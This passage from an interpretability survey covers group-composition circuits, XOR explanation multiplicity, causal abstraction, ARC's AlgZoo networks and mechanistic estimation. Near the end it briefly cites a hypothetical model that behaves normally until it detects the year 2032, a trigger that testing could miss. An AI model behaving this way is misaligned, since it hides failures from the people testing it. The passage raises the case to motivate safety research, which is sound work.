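If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, a neuron's output weight is −1 for candidates that make the move it tests for and ½ for all others. The correct candidate, which moves nothing, scores ½ × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. The candidate that swaps corners 1 and 2 and the one that swaps corners 2 and 3 each score −1 + ½ × 3 = 0.5. The other three candidates score −1.

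Other inputs change which neurons fire, but the correct answer still scores 2 and the wrong ones still score 0.5 or −1. This is because x and y only move corners to other corners, and the circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners, all using the same direction. A candidate's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance.

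The coset account was not specific enough to guarantee correct answers. Many choices of values cancel when an item ends up in the tested place, but some also nearly cancel when it doesn't. The matrix account did not explain the ReLU step. Still, both teams described the individual weights correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that an input's weights to a neuron come from a ρ-set exactly when they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets.

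The new account may also explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than its sign-multiplied version. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the first and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across the seven representations, the size of the smallest ρ-set is a better match than matrix size for how often networks learned each one. The six-dimensional representation, which no network learned, would need 400 neurons, but the layer has only 128. The layer's size isn't a strict limit, though, because some networks learned a five-dimensional representation whose complete circuit needs 144 neurons.

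### How much of the accuracy each explanation guarantees

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set explanation exactly. Because of bi-equivariance, running this network once gives the correct answer's lead on every input. The program then counts the input pairs where this lead is larger than the greatest possible difference between the idealised and real logits.

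They applied this program to 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. They also wrote a proof based on the coset explanation, but the proof gave no guarantee for any of the networks.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The ρ-set proof guaranteed 50.4 percent accuracy on average, but it guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. In many of the failures, Wu and colleagues found that the network did not match their explanation, because its neurons used different directions or some pairs of points had no neuron. For the 55 networks without these problems, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

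This is good evidence for the ρ-set explanation in about half the networks. The zero for cosets is harder to interpret. It shows that Wu and colleagues couldn't derive a guarantee from cosets alone, but it doesn't show that the coset tests are absent, since their own circuit contains them. They concede that their proof may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, and they still regard the coset account as a partial explanation.

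### Other groups and other activation functions

The ρ-set explanation fits some groups much less well. It failed for 48 of 100 networks trained on permutations of four items, and for 78 of 100 trained on the even permutations of five items. Wu and colleagues found the same single-neuron patterns in every group they examined, so what they don't fully understand is how the neurons combine.

McCracken and colleagues say the coset result refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. That is fair for the multiplication step in the ReLU networks that fit the ρ-set explanation, but the best available account of those networks' weights still uses irreducible representations.

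More recent theory supports the role of representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of training on modular addition to every finite group. The networks have one hidden layer with a squaring activation function and are trained on all input pairs. From random starting weights, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, counting a representation and its complex conjugate as one. The neuron's weights for x, y and the answer also align, so that each is proportional to a product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed a similar alignment in ReLU networks.

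The theorem doesn't imply that the neurons test for cosets, because weights can satisfy its conditions without being constant on any coset. Squaring also directly multiplies x's contribution by y's. With suitably varied neurons, these products can add up to the entries of a matrix product, so Chughtai and colleagues' explanation may describe squaring networks better than the ReLU networks they studied.

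## Tiny logic networks with many valid explanations

The matrix and coset explanations both fit the permutation networks, and researchers needed a third explanation to see how the two were related. Researchers can more easily find out how often several explanations fit the same network when the task is small enough to list the candidates and count those that fit. One such task is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

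### Two readings of two neurons

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the XOR of x and y:

output = ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

| x | y | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network counts the true inputs. The two neurons together encode the count, with (0, 0) for none, (1, 0) for one and (2, 1) for two. The output is 1 if the count is one.

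Another explanation is that the network computes "or, but not and". The first neuron is above zero when at least one input is true, which makes it an "or". The second is above zero only when both are true, which makes it an "and".

Interchange tests support both explanations. Suppose any output above 0.5 means true. Copying both neurons' values from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0, as the counting explanation predicts. Copying only the second neuron's value changes the output to 1 − 2 = −1, which is false, as "or, but not and" predicts. Each explanation correctly predicts every swap it covers. "Or, but not and" covers more swaps, because the counting explanation treats the two neurons as a unit and makes no prediction about changing one alone. That is a reason to prefer "or, but not and", though it doesn't explain why the first neuron outputs 2 for (1,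 1).

The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if an analyst can match each of the algorithm's intermediate values to a part of the network, so that changing the value has the same effect on the answer as changing the part. In practice, analysts run many interchange tests and report the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

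### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a slightly larger XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in both orders that researchers use.

In the circuit-first approach, the analyst finds a circuit and then works out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subgraph on its own and kept those that got every answer right. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a cutoff that turns its activation into true or false. A set of labels was valid if each neuron's truth value followed from those of the neurons feeding into it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

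In the algorithm-first approach, the analyst proposes an algorithm and then looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit, and these use only six sets of cutoffs. The four explanations that share a set of cutoffs give every neuron the same truth value on all four inputs. They differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of its inputs that never occurs.

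The choice of cutoff is a more serious ambiguity. One neuron's activation falls as the number of true inputs rises, so a low cutoff separates the case where both inputs are true from the rest, while a higher cutoff separates the case where neither is true. An analyst who let this neuron represent a count from 0 to 2 would not have to choose between these readings, so some of the ambiguity comes from requiring its value to be either true or false.

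In the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed the algorithm-first test. One is "or, but not and". Another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same neurons with true and false swapped. The other two add a redundant step to these. All four are essentially variants of one idea, but it is still uncertain which neurons implement it, because either of two neurons can serve as the "or".

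Near-duplicates probably inflate the counts for other networks too, but the counts also grow quickly with network width. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

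Larger networks also have multiple valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits in three small pretrained language models, using questions that need two steps. In one, the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can answer "Scar".

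For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together changed it, this happened in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

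### What happens when any mapping is allowed

Trained networks often spread an algorithm's intermediate values over many neurons. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The expected algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find the results for the two pairs in separate groups of neurons. They could find them after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along new axes.

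A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of values. The analyst swaps some of the new values between inputs, then converts the list back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves the task fits every network that meets five conditions:

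- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, even if there are infinitely many.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's intermediate values in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can convert them into whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, the map converts the new values back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map therefore computes the algorithm itself, whatever method the network uses.

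The two-neuron XOR network fails the second condition because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations, so no map can recover x from its hidden layer. This rules out any explanation in which the hidden layer stores x, such as "if x is true, answer the opposite of y; otherwise answer y". Explanations of large transformers can't be ruled out this way, because Sutter and colleagues proved that, with exact arithmetic, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely meets the second condition.

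They also trained alignment maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm stores whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that to choose a name. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

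Two other results show that a map that exists in theory may be hard to learn or may not generalise. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. In a separate experiment with the pairs task, interchange accuracy for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object stayed near 50 percent even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small.

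### Ways to narrow the choice

Geiger and colleagues respond that a claim about which algorithm a network implements always depends on which maps between the network and the algorithm the analyst allows. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that nearly any object runs nearly any program if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are too loose.

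The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a language model has a direction that controls the verb, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". It also has an unused neuron that outputs −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Both words are singular, so the value along the verb direction is −0.5 for each. An analyst who rotates the axes by 45 degrees can treat the sum of the two values as a single variable, which is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman".

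Copying this sum from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises it by 2, and the rotation splits the increase equally between the two directions. The verb direction moves from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The researchers used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found similar misleading features in real language models, in both grammar and two-digit addition.

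Other precautions include assigning each variable its own part of the network and changing several variables at once. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that such measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation that fits. This would rule out the XOR formulas with a redundant step, but it would not decide between two equally simple placements of the same formula. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Analysts who use alignment maps must balance the map's simplicity against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

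A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation needs only to make useful predictions or let people control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about implementation are best studied through generalisation and prediction. I find this the most practical reply, because it suggests a test: 

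an analyst can try the map on new kinds of input, as Sutter and colleagues did with unseen names.

### Treating several explanations as equivalent

Having many rival explanations is less of a problem if they are versions of one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the circuits examined in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable, so analysts have to test for equivalence case by case.

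Sun and Toneva proved limits on how far apart two explanations can be. Let ε be the distance between the explanations, based on how far a network that implements one can be from the nearest network that implements the other. Let d be the error when a linear map translates between the activations of two networks, one for each explanation. Then, under some assumptions about how activations reflect circuits:

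ε ≥ (d − e) / (L + 1)

Here e allows for differences between the networks' outputs and for imprecision in their activations, and L limits how much the activations can change when the circuit changes slightly. If d is 5, e is 1 and L is 1, the explanations are at least 2 apart.

Sun and Toneva also proved an upper limit, so similar activations imply similar explanations. But this limit grows with the variety of networks that each explanation covers, so it is of little use for an explanation as vague as "the network computes XOR", which covers every network that gives the right answers.

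They tried their similarity test on language models completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. The average similarity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families. The test can therefore detect a difference in method, though it doesn't show which description of a network is correct.

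### When hard tasks leave less choice

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) start from the idea that harder tasks leave fewer ways for a network of a given size to succeed. They consider two networks whose pre-activations in two neighbouring layers match after a linear map. Each neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer must then match a single neuron in the other network, apart from scale. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its pre-activation falls on both sides of zero and its output affects the next layer.

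The proof relies on the kink in ReLU at zero. ReLU(u) bends where u = 0, while ReLU(u + v) bends where u + v = 0. If two networks bend in different places, a linear map can't make them match in the next layer.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on how hard the task is. If a layer has n neurons, and every network of the same design needs to use at least m neurons in that layer to solve the task, then at least m/n of the layer's neurons have a match. For a task that requires 8 of 10 neurons, the guarantee is 80 percent. The guarantee is much weaker for an easy task in a layer with many spare neurons, which may help explain why the number of XOR explanations grew so quickly with width.

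Yamins and Nayebi also proved that, in networks without redundant neurons, a match in the final layer implies a match in the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly rare set of weights. They have not shown that real networks lack redundant neurons or that training avoids the exceptional weights. In transformers, the results cover MLP neurons and attention heads, but not the individual entries in the running list of numbers at each position.

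Giving the same answers also doesn't guarantee that two networks match in the final layer. The modular-addition transformers gave the same answers but used different key frequencies, and no linear map turns waves of one frequency into waves of another. Where the theorems do apply, they match neurons between networks but don't determine what those neurons mean. Even if every XOR network contained the same two neurons, an analyst could still interpret them as a count or as "or, but not and".

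## A 432-parameter network that resists full explanation

The tiny XOR networks had thousands of explanations that fit them perfectly, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't fully explain most of the small networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection it released in January 2026. The collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or weights, that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

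The modulo-113 transformer has about 500 times as many weights as the 432-parameter network but is easier to explain, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. Almost all of the transformer uses waves of a few frequencies, and an analyst who recognises them can describe hundreds of neurons with one formula. No comparable pattern is known in the smaller network.

### Finding the second-largest number

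The network receives ten numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. For the shorter sequence 4, 9, 7, the answer would be the third position. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A recurrent network reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a list of neuron activations, called its hidden state, which starts at zero. At each step it applies the same weights:

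new state = ReLU(W × old state + v × input)

W is a table of weights between the neurons, and v holds each neuron's input weight. After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden state into one logit for each position.

ARC built a two-neuron version by hand for sequences of two numbers, where the second largest is simply the smaller. If the neurons' current activations are h₁ and h₂ and the next input is x, the update is:

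new h₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)

new h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)

The logits are h₁ − h₂ for the first position and h₂ − h₁ for the second. For the inputs 3 and 1, the pre-activations at the first step are 3 and −3, so the hidden state is (3, 0). At the second step, the pre-activations are −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the hidden state becomes (0, 2). The logits are (−2, 2), so the network correctly outputs the second position.

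This works for any two different numbers x and y. The pre-activations at the second step are always y − x and x − y, and so are the logits.

### Deducing an error rate from ten weights

The trained network of this shape has 10 parameters and gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC deduced this error rate from the weights. It first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's answers. The other weights then had the same signs as in the handmade version but different sizes.

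Each ReLU neuron is either on or off at each step, and this divides the plane of possible pairs (x, y) into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within a wedge, the second position's logit minus the first's equals ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. This difference should be positive when x is larger than y and negative when y is larger.

The sign is always right in four of the wedges. In one, for example, y > x > 0 and b > a, so ax − by must be negative.

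The other two wedges lie around the line x = y. There the network switches its answer at the line ax = by, so it would make no mistakes there if a and b were equal. In the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only on pairs between the lines y = x and y = (a/b)x, which are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart. These pairs form a sliver on each side of the origin, covering 1/2,048 of a radian in total. Every direction from the origin is equally likely for these inputs, and a full turn is 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 12,900, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

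### Two tests of an explanation

ARC calls such a result a mechanistic estimate, because it is derived from the network's structure and not from its answers on a sample of inputs. Unlike a compact proof, it comes with no guarantee. It can also be very crude. For example, before looking at any weights, an analyst could estimate that a network with ten possible answers is right 10 percent of the time. ARC therefore uses two ways to tell good estimates from bad ones.

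The more practical test compares a mechanistic estimate with random sampling. The estimate passes if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is q, estimating it from n random inputs gives an average squared error of q(1 − q)/n. At 95.3 percent accuracy, 1,000 inputs leave a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points, and four times as many inputs halve it. An estimate for one network might be close by luck, so ARC averages over many versions of the network with random noise added to the weights. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations matched the accuracy of tens of thousands of samples.

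ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always match sampling if it has suitable advice about the network.

The other test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. A check that had an even chance of failing counts as 1 bit of surprise, and a coincidence with odds of 1 in 2,048 counts as 11. The analyst adds the surprise in the explanation's own checks to any that remains about the network's accuracy. For the 10-parameter network, the checks total about 40 bits and almost no surprise remains about its accuracy.

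| What the analyst checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2,048 in the other two wedges | 22 |

ARC defines a network as fully understood if this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC says 40 bits "plausibly matches" that number, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. This is a judgement, since ARC has no direct measurement of the optimisation. The size of the weights gives only an upper limit, which would be 320 bits if each weight takes 32.

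Checking wedges one at a time stops working for longer sequences, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The explanation would contain far more bits of surprise than the weights take up. The 32-parameter network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5 percent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates roughly matched those from sampling, but ARC was less sure that they amounted to full understanding.

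### Five readable neurons and eleven others

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other fourteen, and their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1. With exact values, the updates would be:

new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

The table follows them through the inputs 2, 5 and 3.

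| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the current one, or zero if none was positive. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the current number exceeds that value, so the sum of the two is the running maximum.

Neurons 6 and 7 build on these two. Neuron 7 computes the gap between the running maximum and the current input, which is 5 − 3 = 2 at the last step above. Neuron 6 computes the same gap but ignores the input just before the current one. Without the 5, the maximum is 3, so neuron 6 outputs 0. Neuron 1 combines the other four in a similar way and leaves out the input two steps back.

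Such leave-one-out maxima are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. ARC extended the idea to a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 percent accurate.

The trained network doesn't seem to be just a less precise version of the handmade one. It has only 16 neurons, so it can't contain a copy of the handmade network, which uses 22. ARC found no counterpart in the handmade network for most of the trained network's neurons, and most of the 11 neurons it couldn't read have denser connections. ARC's explanation also relies on approximations. Treating a weight of about 1 as exactly 1 causes little error in neuron 2, but the errors grow as later neurons build on earlier ones, and ARC did not work out their combined effect on the answers.

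Readers of ARC's post made some progress on the rest. One found a formula for the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how many steps ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variance, though only about 95 percent for some groups of inputs. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

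Another reader set every input except the two largest to zero, which raised accuracy to 100 percent. With these simpler inputs, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size indicates which of the two numbers comes first. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

When a commenter asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy, the reader used the fact that a large input sets off a fairly stable pattern of neurons switching on and off. If an analyst knows the pattern, the ReLU steps become ordinary weighted sums, and all the steps after the second large input combine into a single table of weights. This is a real advance in describing the network, but it applies to sequences with two large numbers and eight zeros, on which the network makes no mistakes. To estimate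 the network's accuracy, an analyst has to explain how the other eight numbers cause it to fail 4.7 percent of the time.

### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC has since turned to networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction, where untrained networks are the base case and the changes made by training are the much harder inductive step.

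The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate without running it. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4 and receives two independent standard normal inputs. Its pre-activation is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its average output after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2. In the next layer, the inputs are no longer normal or independent, so the estimator has to track further statistics and approximate them. ARC's methods outperform sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

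The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public competition to find better methods, which ARC launched with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants write a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a fixed limit on computation. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected that the best algorithms would not use it.

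In the first main phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports. The networks in that phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. A contestant who writes as jamesrahenry and came 133rd of 311 describes a test in which one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value. Even with those replacements, the method would have come only about fifth.

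The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make formulas more competitive. This fits a comparison by jamesrahenry, who found that the two approaches performed almost equally well at the first phase's dimensions and that formulas did better in wider, shallower networks. Submissions for the second phase, which carried $100,000 in prizes, closed in October 2026.

These results suggest another explanation for the failure on the 432-parameter network. Each of its ten steps acts like a layer, and approximation errors pass from one to the next. If formulas have trouble matching sampling even when there is no learned algorithm to find, then their failure to match it on this network doesn't show that its algorithm is especially obscure. The difficulty may partly be tracking small errors, whatever algorithm the network learned.

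### A rule that the network did not learn

ARC knows what its network was supposed to compute, but readers of a challenge that the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper posted in February 2023 did not have that information. Casper published two networks without revealing the rules he had used to label their training data, and asked readers to work out the rules and the networks' mechanisms. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge for the first network, which was trained on images.

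The second was a one-layer transformer that receives two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and answers 0 or 1. It has the same 12,769 possible inputs as the modulo-113 network and labels 98.6 percent of them correctly, but Casper's rule is very different from addition. The rule starts a score at zero, adds 3 if x² < 200√y, and subtracts 2 if y² < 600√x. It then rounds x^1.5 down to a whole number, takes the remainder after division by 8, and adds that remainder minus 5 to the score. Some low scores receive a final correction, and the label is 1 unless the score is negative. For x = 10 and y = 20, the score is 3 − 2 + (7 − 5) = 3, so the label is 1.

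Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network doesn't carry out these steps. When they fixed its attention at its average values, it still got 92.7 percent of the labels right. Two directions in the activations then largely determine the answer. The network answers 1 if the values along both directions are above their thresholds, and the MLP does little more than compute this "and". The researchers concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training data in compressed form and filled in the gaps from nearby examples. It would be unreasonable to expect anyone to recover Casper's rule from these weights.

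*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* disputes this and argues that the network has a coherent algorithm. When the labels for each x are arranged in a row by increasing y, they switch between 0 and 1 at most twice. An algorithm can store each row's pattern and the points where it switches, then compare y with those points. Four carefully chosen neurons out of the MLP's 1,024 reproduce the network's answers in 98.7 percent of cases, and each pushes the output towards one answer over part or all of certain rows. Attention also matters more than the first solution assumed. Fixing all the attention heads at their averages preserves 92.9 percent of the network's answers, while leaving two of them free preserves 98.9 percent.

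The author had not independently tested this mechanism and does not claim to be certain of it. Even if it is right, the two accounts are more similar than they sound, because 113 stored rows, each with its own change points, are still a kind of compressed table. Casper's formula is not part of either account of the network.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider this a failure, because they wanted to know what the network does, and the original rule would not have improved their predictions. Casper agreed that it was no loss for mechanistic interpretability in general, but he argued that researchers in the field had usually chosen the problems they solved, favoring ones that were easier to study. He thought this had encouraged a harmful belief that networks, deep down, learn neat programs. He meant his challenges to show how researchers do on problems they haven't chosen themselves.

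### What small networks are good for

The criticism applies well to modular addition, where mathematicians had a suitable theory before anybody looked at the weights. That success does not show how often networks learn something equally tidy. People usually defend small tasks on the grounds that analysts can check their explanations completely, and the dispute over Casper's transformer supports this defence. Both sides could test their claims on all 12,769 inputs, so they disagree about what to call the mechanism but almost entirely agree on how often it gives the same answer as the network.

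AlgZoo partly answers Casper's criticism. ARC chose the tasks, but it published networks it could not explain, so it did not select only successes. The defence is weaker here, though, because the inputs are real numbers and no one can list them all. An analyst can inspect all 432 weights but must still test a sample of inputs or deduce how the network behaves.

Small tasks also remain useful for practice. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks for readers to reverse-engineer, including one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

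### Full understanding or useful understanding

ARC presented AlgZoo as a contribution to a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" visions of interpretability. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes the pragmatic position that explaining a small part of a large model can be useful if it helps with a specific safety problem, and that even a complete explanation of a toy network has little value unless it does the same.

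The ambitious side wants to explain all of a network's behaviour. ARC shares that aim but thinks researchers pursuing it have put too much work into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers understanding the AlgZoo networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

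ARC wants complete explanations for safety reasons. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests might never include the trigger, and an explanation that leaves out a small part of the model might leave out the part that responds to it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the remedy ARC hopes for. Developers would track the structure that training adds to a model, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate, all without needing an example of the failure.

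A pragmatist could accept all of this and still doubt that the method will be ready in time, since it doesn't yet work for 16 neurons. ARC says that partial success at estimating rare failures could have practical benefits. The two sides disagree mostly about which work is likely to prove useful, and AlgZoo supports each of them in part. It shows that complete explanation is further away than the modular-addition result suggested, and that a good partial explanation can leave most of a network's errors unexplained.

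### Whether ARC's standard is too strict

In the ordinary sense, understanding comes in degrees and doesn't require predicting error rates. A teacher who can explain long division understands it, even if she can't calculate how often her pupils will get it wrong. By this standard, ARC understands a good part of what neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 do.

But unlike the pupil's mistakes, which aren't part of long division, a network's mistakes are part of what it does. If an analyst used the 99 percent accurate handmade network to explain the trained one, she would expect the trained network to fail on 1 percent of sequences. It fails on 4.7 percent, so nearly four fifths of its errors would be unexplained. It seems fair to ask her to account for them.

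Matching the accuracy of random sampling is harder to justify as a test of understanding, because its difficulty depends on the quantity being estimated. Sampling measures a 4.7 percent error rate very well. But if a failure happens once in a billion inputs, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none, and even a rough deduction from the weights could be more informative. An explanation might therefore fail ARC's accuracy test and still be valuable for the rare failures that ARC cares about most.

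In another respect the standard is too lenient, because a program could meet it with an excellent estimate that no person can follow. ARC accepts this, describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". In a small example from the contest, according to jamesrahenry, two teams independently discovered that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 makes it three times better, and nobody can derive the number. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it is less interested in finely tuned constants, so it evidently wants more than a low error.

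In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that "mechanistic" has only an informal definition. They had hoped to replace it with a formal property by showing that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by at least a small margin. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires a method only to equal sampling. Beating sampling would not have been enough to identify mechanistic methods, because spreading the sample inputs more evenly than chance often beats random sampling too, without explaining anything about the network.

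ARC's tests therefore measure how well an analyst can predict a network's failures from its weights, which is a reasonable requirement before relying on an explanation for safety. They are a poor definition of understanding, because a person can understand a mechanism without passing them. A program can also pass them without anyone understanding the network. The choice of definition makes little difference for the 432-parameter network so far, because most of its neurons have no tested explanation of how their weights help to find the second-largest number.

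## Addition in large language models: what carries over

Nanda hoped that the methods he had used on the modulo-113 transformer might help explain how language models add. Since 2024, several teams have tried them on language models. These models have thousands of times as many weights as the modulo-113 transformer, and they do ordinary addition, in which 59 + 60 is 119 rather than 6. They could use waves like those in the small networks without using the same algorithm.

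Studies of language models usually describe a wave by its period T, the number of steps it takes to repeat. In the notation for modular networks, T is p/k. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 5, 15 and 95, because its value depends only on a number's last digit. The value of a wave of period 2 depends only on whether the number is even or odd.

Language models read text in pieces called tokens. Most of the models below treat each whole number up to a few hundred as a single token, so each of these numbers has its own embedding, as in the small networks.

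### Approximate size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 percent of unseen questions correctly.

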